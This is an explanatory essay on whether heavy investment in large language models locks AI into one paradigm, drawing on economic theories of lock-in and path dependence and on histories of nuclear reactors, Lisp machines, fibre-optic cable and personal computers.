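# Does capital-intensive scaling lock in one AI paradigm, and what follows for safety research?

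## What would it mean for AI to be locked in to one paradigm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and specialised chips to train and run large language models (LLMs). These programs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that now carry out long tasks on their own. Spending on this scale might tie the field to its present methods, making it hard for a better approach, if one exists, to get money, chips and staff.

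Economists say a technology is locked in when firms keep choosing it because switching costs too much, even though a rival would do better once developed. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model shows how early adoption can lead to lock-in. Path dependence is the weaker idea that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on theories of AI risk, path dependence explains how history shapes the development of a technology, while lock-in refers to the processes that make a choice hard to reverse. Coordination between users, organisational routines and sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered) often contribute more to lock-in than technical superiority does.

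Before asking whether AI is locked in, one has to decide what the established technology is. It could be as narrow as the network design inside today's models or as broad as the belief that more computing power makes better AI.

### How companies build today's leading models

An LLM is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these lists, and the model then computes a probability for every token that could come next.

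Most leading models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. In its characteristic operation, attention, the network works out how relevant the other tokens in the passage are to each token and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In "the river burst its bank", for example, the representation of "bank" can draw on "river". Older language networks were recurrent, meaning that they read one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer instead processes the whole input in a single pass, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

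Training usually begins with the model predicting the next token in a passage. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can use enormous quantities of it, and models trained this way can handle a wide range of tasks. Developers then use reinforcement learning. They score the model's answers or actions, for example by using human preferences or testing whether code runs, and train it further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They now also use this stage to teach models to reason at length before answering.

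All of this takes compute, which means either processing power or the number of arithmetic operations a job needs. A plain transformer uses every parameter to process every token, so training compute grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Models often have billions or trillions of parameters. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes training runs across hundreds of thousands of GPUs that operate at 40% to 70% of their theoretical speed. The chips need fast links so they can work as one machine, and enough power to run them all. A company must pay for most of this before the model earns anything.

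*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it covers. Algorithmic improvements common to all developers raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. But further from the frontier, the compute needed to reach a modest level of ability fell by a factor of as much as 8,000. Capital therefore matters most for firms that want the best model. These figures cover only language models, so they can't be used to estimate what a very different kind of AI would cost to develop.

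### What Kuhn and Dosi meant by a paradigm

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He applied it to a scientific achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. In his first example, from optics, the paradigm determined which experiments were worth doing. Eighteenth-century physicists followed Newton in treating light as a stream of particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies, which early wave theorists had not done.

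Kuhn called research under a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles, where the solver expects an answer and knows roughly what it will look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes what happens when scientists can't solve the puzzles. They ignore or explain away the first anomalies. If troublesome ones pile up, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, which ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm takes over. The new paradigm has to solve most of the puzzles that caused the crisis and keep most of the old one's problem-solving power, though some earlier explanations may be lost.

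Kuhn used "paradigm" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete piece of work that others copy and extend, such as the 2017 transformer. In the broad sense, it is the whole set of theories, instruments, values and habits that a community shares. In AI, that set includes the conviction that larger models trained on more data will be better.

Kuhn did not regard the neglect of rival ideas as a fault. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he discussed Aristarchus, who put the sun at the centre of the universe in the third century BC, some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Kuhn argued that astronomers had no good reason to adopt the idea, because the earth-centred system did not yet have any problem that a sun-centred one could have fixed. He thought science moves fastest by using its existing tools while they keep working. Comparing science to manufacturing,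 he wrote that "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it".

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) applied the idea to industry. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems, using selected principles from natural science and selected material technologies. A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that engineers then follow. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of electronic components. Engineers who worked on vacuum tubes tried to reduce heat loss, improve the vacuum and make the tubes smaller and more reliable. When solid-state components replaced the tubes, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more, so the measure of progress changed too.

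Dosi and Nelson call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a change of paradigm. By this definition, all of the rapid improvement in language models in recent years could be normal progress, and a new paradigm might start with modest results.

Kuhn and Dosi give economic forces different roles. Kuhn held that scientists settle their disputes almost entirely by how well the competing ideas solve puzzles. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of Dosi's 1982 article, points out that for Dosi, economic and institutional forces help to select a paradigm in the first place. Dosi also warned that the likeness between science and technology might be tenuous. Once a paradigm is in place, however, prices have less influence on which techniques engineers use.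 Cimoli and Dosi (1994) argue in *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning and Development* that engineers build on their own past experience and learn mostly about techniques close to those they already use, so at any given moment they have few alternatives ready to use, whatever the relative costs.

Peine (2006), in *Technological Paradigms Revisited*, argues that those who borrowed from Kuhn kept the shared principles but neglected the exemplar. Peine would centre a technological paradigm on a dominant design, meaning a product layout that an industry settles on, and the style of research that develops around it. In AI, this would put the transformer at the centre. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, follows Dosi more closely and puts scaling at the centre. The rule of thumb that directs research is to use more compute, more data and larger models. If Moggi is right, heavy investment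 is part of how researchers in this paradigm look for improvements, not simply an outside force that keeps the paradigm in place.

### Five levels at which lock-in could occur

Much of the disagreement over AI paradigms comes from people meaning different things by the word. It helps to separate five.

| Level | What it consists of | What a change would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale computing | The commitment to improving AI with more chips, power and data | A method that matches the best systems on modest hardware |
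| Learning and search | Systems gain abilities from data and feedback, and by searching through options | Programmers write the knowledge and the rules themselves |
| Language-model recipe | Prediction of text and other data, then reinforcement learning | A system that learns mainly by acting in an environment |
| Transformer | Layers of attention | A network that keeps a running memory of fixed size |
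| Leading firms | The few companies that can pay for frontier training | A newcomer overtakes them, with or without a new method |

The arrival of the transformer shows how one level can change while others stay the same. By 2015, deep neural networks had overtaken older statistical methods in tasks such as machine translation, and many of these networks were recurrent. The transformer, introduced in 2017, then displaced the recurrent architecture. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the technical evolution of large models, counts this among the "paradigm shifts" of language modelling. But researchers still trained networks by adjusting parameters to reduce error, and they still used GPUs. They also kept the task of predicting the next word, which they had given recurrent networks well before 2017.

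Since then, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the basic design has changed less than the size of the models, their training data and the methods of alignment (the further training that makes a model behave as its developers intend).

A larger change came when machine learning displaced symbolic AI. Much of the field had been symbolic, with researchers writing down facts and rules of inference explicitly. Moggi treats the move to statistical learning as a change of paradigm because knowledge now sits in parameters that nobody wrote, and research effort has shifted from representing knowledge to gathering data and enlarging models. Reversing that move would mean abandoning the language-model recipe too. The recipe could also be replaced while the transformer stays in use, since engineers can train the same architecture on video or robot movements.

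The leading firms' position seems to depend more on compute than on any particular design. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes that a company is unlikely to stay ahead without access to rapidly growing computing resources, and Moggi argues that scaling itself concentrates the industry. Both arguments would apply to any method that rewards scale. The same few companies could therefore dominate AI through several changes of architecture, and a cheap new method would threaten them more than an expensive one.

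### Broad and narrow definitions of the current paradigm

Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes one of the most explicit definitions of the current paradigm. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes the current paradigm as techniques built on three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn those resources into abilities, and inventing algorithms that use them more efficiently. It gives as examples LLMs and the combination of deep reinforcement learning with search that DeepMind used to play Go. It also includes the tools and agent software that developers build around models.

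This definition covers the top two rows of the table and does not specify an architecture. Since the paradigm includes new algorithms, a successor to the transformer would count as progress within it.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) draw the boundary much more tightly in *The Transformer Paradigm*, where they regard the transformer as a new paradigm within deep learning, in a limited version of Kuhn's sense. Training fixes the weights (the numbers that transform the input) in a simple neural network, whereas attention in a transformer computes some of them afresh from the text the model is reading and then applies them to that same text. This boundary is weakened because Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge that earlier networks also generated some of their own weights, and that other architectures could work on the same principle. A successor might therefore replace the transformer but keep the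 feature that they think made it new.

Critics of LLMs also disagree about where one paradigm ends and another begins. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander arranges the main advances as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning (about 2010) and the transformer (2017) to models that reason before answering (2024). He asks people who say AGI needs a new paradigm how far back up the tree researchers must go. On his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun would restart from deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else. LeCun's alternative might not count as a new paradigm under DeepMind's definition.

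The answer to the title question depends largely on how "paradigm" is defined. If the paradigm is the transformer, lock-in is a fairly specific claim, and there is a precedent against it, because the field abandoned recurrent networks within a few years (though with far less money committed than now). If the paradigm is learning at scale, the claim is much broader and harder to test. Under either definition, continued dominance proves little, since people also stay with a technology because it is the best one available. Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to continue because it has a strong record, faces no obviously insurmountable barrier and has no clear competitor of similar promise. The lack of a competitor is ambiguous evidence, since it could mean either that learning at scale is the best approach or that alternatives have never had the resources for a fair test.

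A broad definition can also hide changes that matter in practice. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that a model's goals might drift as it reasons and learns during use, partly because present architectures give up some capacity for long chains of sequential reasoning so that training can run in parallel. They think reasoning powerful enough to cause this drift might require a significant architectural innovation. Such an innovation would fall within the paradigm as they define it, but could bring back the risk that their plan defers.

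Safety researchers do most of their work on existing models, for instance by examining the inside of transformers or reading the reasoning that models write out, so they need to know how much of it would carry over to a different kind of AI. Forecasters, who extrapolate from the growth of compute and the record of language models, need to know how likely a new paradigm is, at which level it would come, and whether it would continue the existing trend or break with it.

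## How does lock-in work, and when does it break?

A market can lock in to one technology even when every buyer makes a sensible choice, as happens in W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, so nobody can wait to see which technology does better. Each adopter chooses whichever has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Each adoption raises that technology's payoff for everyone who comes later, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

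*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, gives figures for the model. The first R-type to arrive would get 10 from A and 8 from B, an S-type would get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first all adopters follow their own taste, so A's lead over B rises by one with each R-type and falls by one with each S-type, like a running count of heads against tails. Suppose chance has given A 45 adopters and B 24. The next S-type would get 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 from A and 10 + 2.4 = 12.4 from B, so it chooses A. Once A's lead passes 20, every later adopter of either type chooses A. If B's lead had passed 20 instead, they would all choose B.

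Random arrivals eventually produce a lead that large, after about 440 adopters on average with these figures (21 squared, by a standard result on random walks). Someone who knew every payoff could predict that one technology would take over the market but not which one, since each has an even chance. If R-types preferred A by 3 points instead of 2, B would need a lead of more than 30 to win them over, and A's chance of winning would rise to about 60%.

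The result depends on returns that keep increasing. If each adoption lowered a technology's payoff, adopters would turn away from whichever technology was ahead, and the two technologies would end up with equal shares regardless of the order in which adopters arrived. Arthur notes that both can also survive if the benefits of further adoption level off. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, add that a market may stay divided even under increasing returns if its adopters differ enough.

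Lock-in gets harder to reverse as the lead grows. When A leads by 25, an S-type values it only 0.5 more than B, so a subsidy of 1 for B would win the S-types back. When A leads by 120, the difference is 10, and the same subsidy would be too small to win them back.

Neither technology in this example is better for everybody. In a second example, from his 1989 article, Arthur gave all adopters the same payoffs but let B improve faster than A.

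| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The first adopter picks A because its return is 10 and B's is 4, and that choice makes A more attractive to the second adopter. No one ever adopts B, although its return would be higher than A's if enough people used it. An AI method that began well behind today's models but improved faster with investment would be in the same position as B.

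### Where increasing returns come from

Large-scale production often lowers the cost of each unit. Castaldi and Dosi point out that in chemical plants, output grows with the volume of the tanks and pipes, while their cost grows with the surface area. Information, such as the parameters of a trained language model, is another case, because it is expensive to produce but people can reuse it any number of times without wearing it out.

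Technologies also improve because people use them. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers had experience with real designs in flight. Castaldi and Dosi stress that much of this knowledge lies in practitioners' skills and working habits, which outsiders can't easily learn. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, sees a similar effect in research, where students spend years mastering established methods and later, as reviewers, judge proposals for new ones.

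Complementary goods add to the advantage. As more households bought VHS recorders, video shops stocked more VHS films, which gave the next buyer a reason to prefer VHS to Sony's Betamax. Expectations can help a system even earlier. The economic historian David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that a system could beat its rivals just because buyers expected it to.

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once engineers have dammed the best sites. Scaling AI could also become more expensive as companies compete for chips and electricity, which would weaken the field's commitment to large-scale computing.

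### When sunk costs should matter

Increasing returns influence anyone choosing a technology, while sunk costs affect only firms that already own equipment. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) says these firms should keep an inferior technology as long as its running cost is below the full cost of the new one.

Suppose a firm's machines cost 3 to run per unit of output. A rival technology would cost 4 per unit, including the new machines it needs, so the firm keeps what it has. Another rival technology can run on the firm's existing machines at a cost of 1 per unit, so the firm adopts it immediately. The original price of the machines doesn't affect either decision.

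If replacing the old machines would add 2 per unit, the firm will switch to the first rival when those machines wear out, because the old technology would then cost 5 per unit and the new one 4. A newcomer with no machines faces these costs from the start, so it may adopt the new technology years before the established firms do.

Resale value also affects whether the firm switches. If it could sell its machines for the equivalent of 1.5 per unit, keeping them would effectively cost 4.5, and the firm would switch immediately. Economists call the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves to its next best use asset specificity, and only that lost value is sunk.

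A large stock of AI chips could hold back a method that needs different hardware and speed up one that can use the same chips. Lock-in therefore depends less on how much companies have spent than on which other methods the chips can run.

Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Lock-in lasts longer when parts of a system have to fit together. Railways have replaced all their original track and rolling stock, but many keep the early gauge because each new piece has to fit the equipment already in use.

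### Do firms throw good money after bad?

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because of what it has already cost, even when stopping would now be better. It is hard to detect in company accounts, because a firm may have paid a lot for a business and kept it simply because the business is good.

Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, got around this problem by studying mergers in which the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares for each share of the target. If the overall stock market rises or falls between the binding agreement and completion, the buyer's cost tends to move with it, for reasons that have little to do with the target's quality. Firms at the upper quartile of these cost changes later sold off the acquired business at a rate 8% to 9% lower than firms at the lower quartile. Guenzel attributes this to individual psychology, with the people who paid more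 becoming more reluctant to sell.

Laboratory evidence is less consistent. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found the usual sunk cost fallacy in people's answers about hypothetical investments. When real money was at stake, the effect reversed, and people who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing cases mostly involve organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition.

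Guenzel's result is the most relevant to large companies, because it concerns real corporate decisions and rests on a credible method for separating cause from effect. But the effect is modest and comes from decisions about selling businesses, not choosing technologies. A similar effect might delay a change of method in AI, but it is unlikely to prevent a clearly profitable one.

### The dispute over QWERTY

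David's article made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. The QWERTY layout grew out of Christopher Sholes's attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop his machine's metal typebars from jamming. It still had no great lead in the early 1880s, when there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States and rivals were appearing that had no typebars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

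David thought touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Its teachers designed it in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers then had a reason to buy the keyboard that trained typists knew, and new typists to learn the one that offices owned. Few employers would pay to train staff on another keyboard, since typists could take the skill to another job. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

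He attributed this to three conditions: the machine and the typist's skill had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists couldn't easily undo their training. He concluded that the market had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

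As Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of only 2% to 6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman has estimated the advantage at about 10%. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems their makers and users faced at the time.

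In their 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis turned the criticism into a general test by separating three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but nobody loses by it. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, the mistake was remediable, because people knew or could have found out that another path was better and could feasibly have taken it. They argued that only the third degree is a market failure, and they doubted that anyone had found a real example.

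They expected such mistakes to be rare because somebody could make money by correcting them. The table of payoffs for A and B shows how. If nobody has yet adopted A, the owner of B could pay the first ten adopters a little over 6 each and the next ten a little over 3 each. B would then catch up with A for just over 90 points in total, which the owner could recover from later users. Waiting makes this more expensive. Once A has 50 adopters and offers a payoff of 15, the same plan costs about 260, even if A gains no more users in the meantime.

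This argument holds only if the technology has an owner who can collect the later profits. Arthur assumed technologies that nobody owns, which is often true of general methods in AI. Google's rivals, for example, built products on the transformer. A company that paid for the early development of a new method might see competitors take much of the benefit, unless it kept the method secret or turned a head start into a lasting lead.

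Defenders of path dependence reply that Liebowitz and Margolis are testing a claim that was never central to the theory. David and Arthur were mainly interested in situations where people must choose before they know how good each option will become. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the same point in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers. Castaldi and Dosi object that almost any outcome can pass the test. The present outcome qualifies as the best one available if a better alternative would now cost too much to reach and nobody made an obviously irrational decision on the way.

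Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that retraining the world's typists wouldn't pay, and the ten-day figure no longer looks credible. However, they did not show that QWERTY won on merit. They suggested that rival keyboard makers could have offered their own typing lessons, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that makers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

Second-degree path dependence is enough to matter for AI. Companies could reasonably stay with language models, given what they know, and still miss a method that would have become better after ten years of work, even if economists wouldn't call that a market failure.

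### What breaks lock-in

A big enough improvement can overcome any lead. In the earlier example, once 200 people have adopted A and nobody has adopted B, A is worth 30 to R-types and 28 to S-types. To attract its first user, a new technology would have to offer nearly three times what A offered at the beginning. Castaldi and Dosi list radical innovations of this sort, including new technological paradigms, among the main forces that have freed economies from earlier choices. Outside events can help by making the old technology worse, as when pests became resistant to the chemicals that farmers relied on.

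A new technology has a much easier task if a converter lets it work with the old system and use what has grown up around it. If the converter passed on the full benefit of A's 200 adopters, worth 20 points, the new technology would need to beat only A's original payoff of 10 to win over an R-type. If it passed on half, the new technology would need to beat 20. The typewriter makers of the 1890s did something similar when they put the QWERTY keyboard on machines with a different mechanism. It was cheaper for them to change their keyboards than for typists to retrain, so the mechanism could change while the layout stayed the same.

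Growth and short equipment lives weaken lock-in because they make past purchases matter less. If an industry doubles its stock of machines every year, the machines it owned when a new technology appeared will make up at most a quarter of the total two years later. In an industry that isn't growing, with machines that last 20 years, the old machines would still make up about 90%. But growth can also strengthen lock-in if new equipment has to match the old. As railways expanded, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined.

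Lock-in is also harder to break when many decision-makers must switch before the benefits arrive. British railways kept their undersized coal wagons for decades, partly because larger ones would save money only after many separate owners had replaced theirs. A handful of companies train the leading AI models, and each could try a new method without waiting for the others. Their customers would hardly notice a change of architecture if the new model accepted the same requests and gave better answers.

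A converter helps only with the part of the system it connects. In the 1980s Apple built a switch into its IIc computer that changed the keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. Users didn't need to buy another machine, but they would still have had to learn to type again. David doubted that people would use the switch much.

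## What happened when earlier technologies attracted heavy investment?

Most nuclear power stations still use a type of reactor that the US Navy chose for its submarines around 1950. The specialised AI computers of the 1980s also attracted eager investors but almost disappeared within about ten years. The later spread of personal computers and the laying of fibre-optic cable around 2000 turned out differently from both.

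### Light-water nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor splits atoms to make heat, which drives turbines. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons from each split so that they split other atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water as the moderator and need enriched uranium. Heavy-water reactors use water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and can run on natural uranium. Britain and France developed a third type, which uses graphite as the moderator and gas to carry away the heat.

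*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy. Submarines need an engine that works without air, which has little to do with generating cheap electricity. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, so light water had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. Britain and France did not bring sizeable heavy-water prototypes into service until 1967.

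Public money helped the whole nuclear industry. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, about 40% of the Commission's research budget went to power reactors. Congress also limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. Up to 2005, that protection may have been worth at least as much as the Commission spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though the estimate is very uncertain.

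The manufacturers then subsidised their customers. General Electric and Westinghouse offered "turnkey" contracts, which fixed the price before construction and left the manufacturer to pay any unforeseen costs. In 1963 General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek plant would generate electricity for 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. The makers of the leading technology subsidised early adopters and extended their lead, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better technology to use such subsidies to prevent lock-in.

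Buyers of light-water reactors had little experience to go on. In 1968 the largest one that had run for a year or more produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Cowan adds that manufacturers' claims of savings from each bigger generation turned out to be far from true. Experience of construction lowered costs only modestly. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second by another 4%. A rival manufacturer could have matched that by paying for two plants, so construction experience alone can't explain the outcome, and expectations and subsidies must have mattered a great deal.

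It is less clear that the rivals were better. In operating records up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better on average than light-water ones. The gap was smaller when Cowan compared countries instead of individual reactors. But these figures don't allow for differences in regulation, and some of the cost estimates for heavy water came from Ontario Hydro, the Canadian utility that ran the reactors. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had also become very reliable by the late 1980s, after a poor start.

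When light-water reactors were chosen, nobody could have known whether another design would prove better. Studies from 1954 estimated that the two main light-water designs would produce electricity at 0.64 and 0.68 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 cents for a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and 1.03 cents for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The engineer who summarised the studies warned that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might fall within the margin of error. On this evidence, light water is at worst a case of second-degree path dependence, meaning a reasonable choice that may have turned out badly.

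The choice has lasted about seventy years. Most reactors in use today are pressurised-water reactors, a light-water design, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. Britain is an exception. Its government kept backing gas-cooled designs, and the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* lists eight advanced gas-cooled reactors among the country's nine. The ninth and newest uses light water.

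### Lisp machines and expert systems

In the 1970s many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language suited to handling symbols and rules. Lisp programs needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on the shared computers of the time, so engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer specially for the language. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the leading manufacturer of such computers by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, compares the MIT machine with the PDP-10, the next best computer for running Lisp. A short program for calculating factorials took up 160 bits on the MIT machine and 576 on the PDP-10.

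In 1980, people from the MIT laboratory founded two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell these machines. Texas Instruments and Xerox soon entered the market too. Many customers wanted the machines for building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. By 1986 the market was worth $200 million and Symbolics had 58% of it, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999). Much of the demand came indirectly from the US government's "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which paid for expert systems without requiring cost-effective results.

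Symbolics competed with general-purpose workstations, powerful desktop computers that companies such as Sun Microsystems sold for all kinds of technical work. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun's prices started at $14,000. Phillips says that programmers got much more done on a Symbolics machine, but a Sun ran Lisp well enough and could run other software too.

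Phillips attributes the result to the sizes of the two markets. The makers of general-purpose chips were much larger and had bigger research budgets, so a company making specialized chips had to improve very quickly just to keep its advantage. By 1999 an ordinary workstation could emulate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as the company's own chips had ever run.

The Lisp computer business collapsed quickly. Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987, Texas Instruments gave up its Lisp computers in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Symbolics tried to adapt by putting its processor on boards that fitted inside Macintosh and Sun computers, but its investors had forced it to delay a cheaper chip and to drop a project that would have let customers run Lisp programs on Intel processors.

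Both histories blame bad management, and managers did make many mistakes. Symbolics, for example, signed ten-year office leases in 1986, just before its sales fell. But Texas Instruments and Xerox, both large, established companies, also left the market. Tom Knight, who designed the original machine, told Phillips that Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better managers.

Cheaper general-purpose workstations displaced the specialised hardware in the same years that customers lost interest in expert systems, which had not performed as promised. The workstations did not bring a new kind of AI, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly an industry can drop specialised machines than of how one AI method replaces another. The sums were also small, with investors putting roughly $110 million into the two start-ups.

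### The fibre-optic boom

The American telecoms boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the bust began in 2000 (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, 2003). Companies spent about $30 billion laying 90 million miles of optical fibre (NYU Stern). By 2002 they were using only 2.7% of the fibre laid in the previous few years (Fierce Network, *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'*).

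Demand had been growing fast. Internet traffic was doubling each year while the industry talked of 1,000% annual growth, according to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message the mathematician Odlyzko (2023) sent to a mailing list for network engineers. Fibre had no serious rival for carrying large amounts of data over long distances. The threat to its owners came from better equipment at each end of the cable, which added to the glut by letting every strand carry far more data.

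Noam (2006) estimates that telecoms shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide and that the industry's debts exceeded $1 trillion. Capital investment halved, and the industry did not stabilise until 2004.

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, classed rights of way and conduits (the buried pipes that hold the cable) as sunk because they have no other use, but not the lasers and switches at the ends, which can be moved or sold. The United States had 19 national networks by 2001, and almost all of their owners were bankrupt in 2002. But companies carried out more than half of the expansion by leasing or swapping space on each other's routes, so they had dug fewer trenches than the number of networks suggests.

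Bankruptcy wiped out the owners' investment, but the fibre stayed in the ground. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, written about a decade later, describes mobile phone companies buying unused fibre to connect their masts. Universities and colleges did too. The share of American academic institutions using such fibre to connect to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011.

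Much of the original cable may never have carried any traffic, though. Odlyzko's impression is that better fibre came on the market before that cable was used, and that carriers pulled the new fibre through empty conduits, since they had often buried four and filled only one. This is an informed guess, as Odlyzko was still asking other engineers for data. If it is right, the most durable part of the investment was the conduits, which could hold whatever cable came next.

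Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, doubts that an AI bust would leave anything so useful behind. Railway track from the 1880s was still in profitable use in the 1920s, and power stations lasted forty to fifty years. Railways also charged by weight and distance, and electricity companies by the kilowatt-hour, so farmers and factories kept most of the benefit of better transport and power.

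Kshirsagar argues that AI differs on both counts. Its chips have useful lives of one to three years, so a new competitor would gain little from a bankrupt data centre. The large cloud companies can also see which uses of their models succeed and then compete with their own customers. The main exception would be open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which would outlast the firms that trained them.

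*Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (IEEE ComSoc, September 2025) put the big technology companies' planned spending on AI data centres at $364 billion to $400 billion. That is several times the cost of the earlier fibre build-out, even after adjusting for inflation.

Kshirsagar's point about chips is persuasive for anyone hoping to compete with the largest companies, which will have newer chips. It is weaker for researchers who want to test a different method, since old chips from a bankruptcy sale might be good enough. Kshirsagar also doesn't discuss how short equipment lives help by weakening lock-in.

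### Computer makers and the personal computer

The management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson suggested in 1986 that how established firms fare under a new technology depends on what it does to their skills. A competence-enhancing change builds on what they already know, while a competence-destroying change demands new skills and makes the old ones less valuable. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* illustrates the distinction with the move to microcomputers.

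In the 1970s, a company that wanted a computer usually bought a mainframe or a smaller minicomputer. The manufacturer often designed its own processor and operating system, and programs written for one make would not normally run on another. The personal computer was much less powerful, but it used standard chips that any firm could buy, and it soon sold in far greater numbers.

IBM, the largest mainframe maker, moved into personal computers early, launching one in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. It was a great success, but competitors could buy the same parts, and IBM lost control of the market it had helped create. Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the PDP-10, also sold personal computers but kept minicomputers and its own designs at the centre of its business. Compaq, a personal computer maker, bought Digital in 1998. In 1999 Phillips wrote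 that Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, whose general-purpose machines had beaten the Lisp computers, were themselves losing ground to Intel's standard chips.

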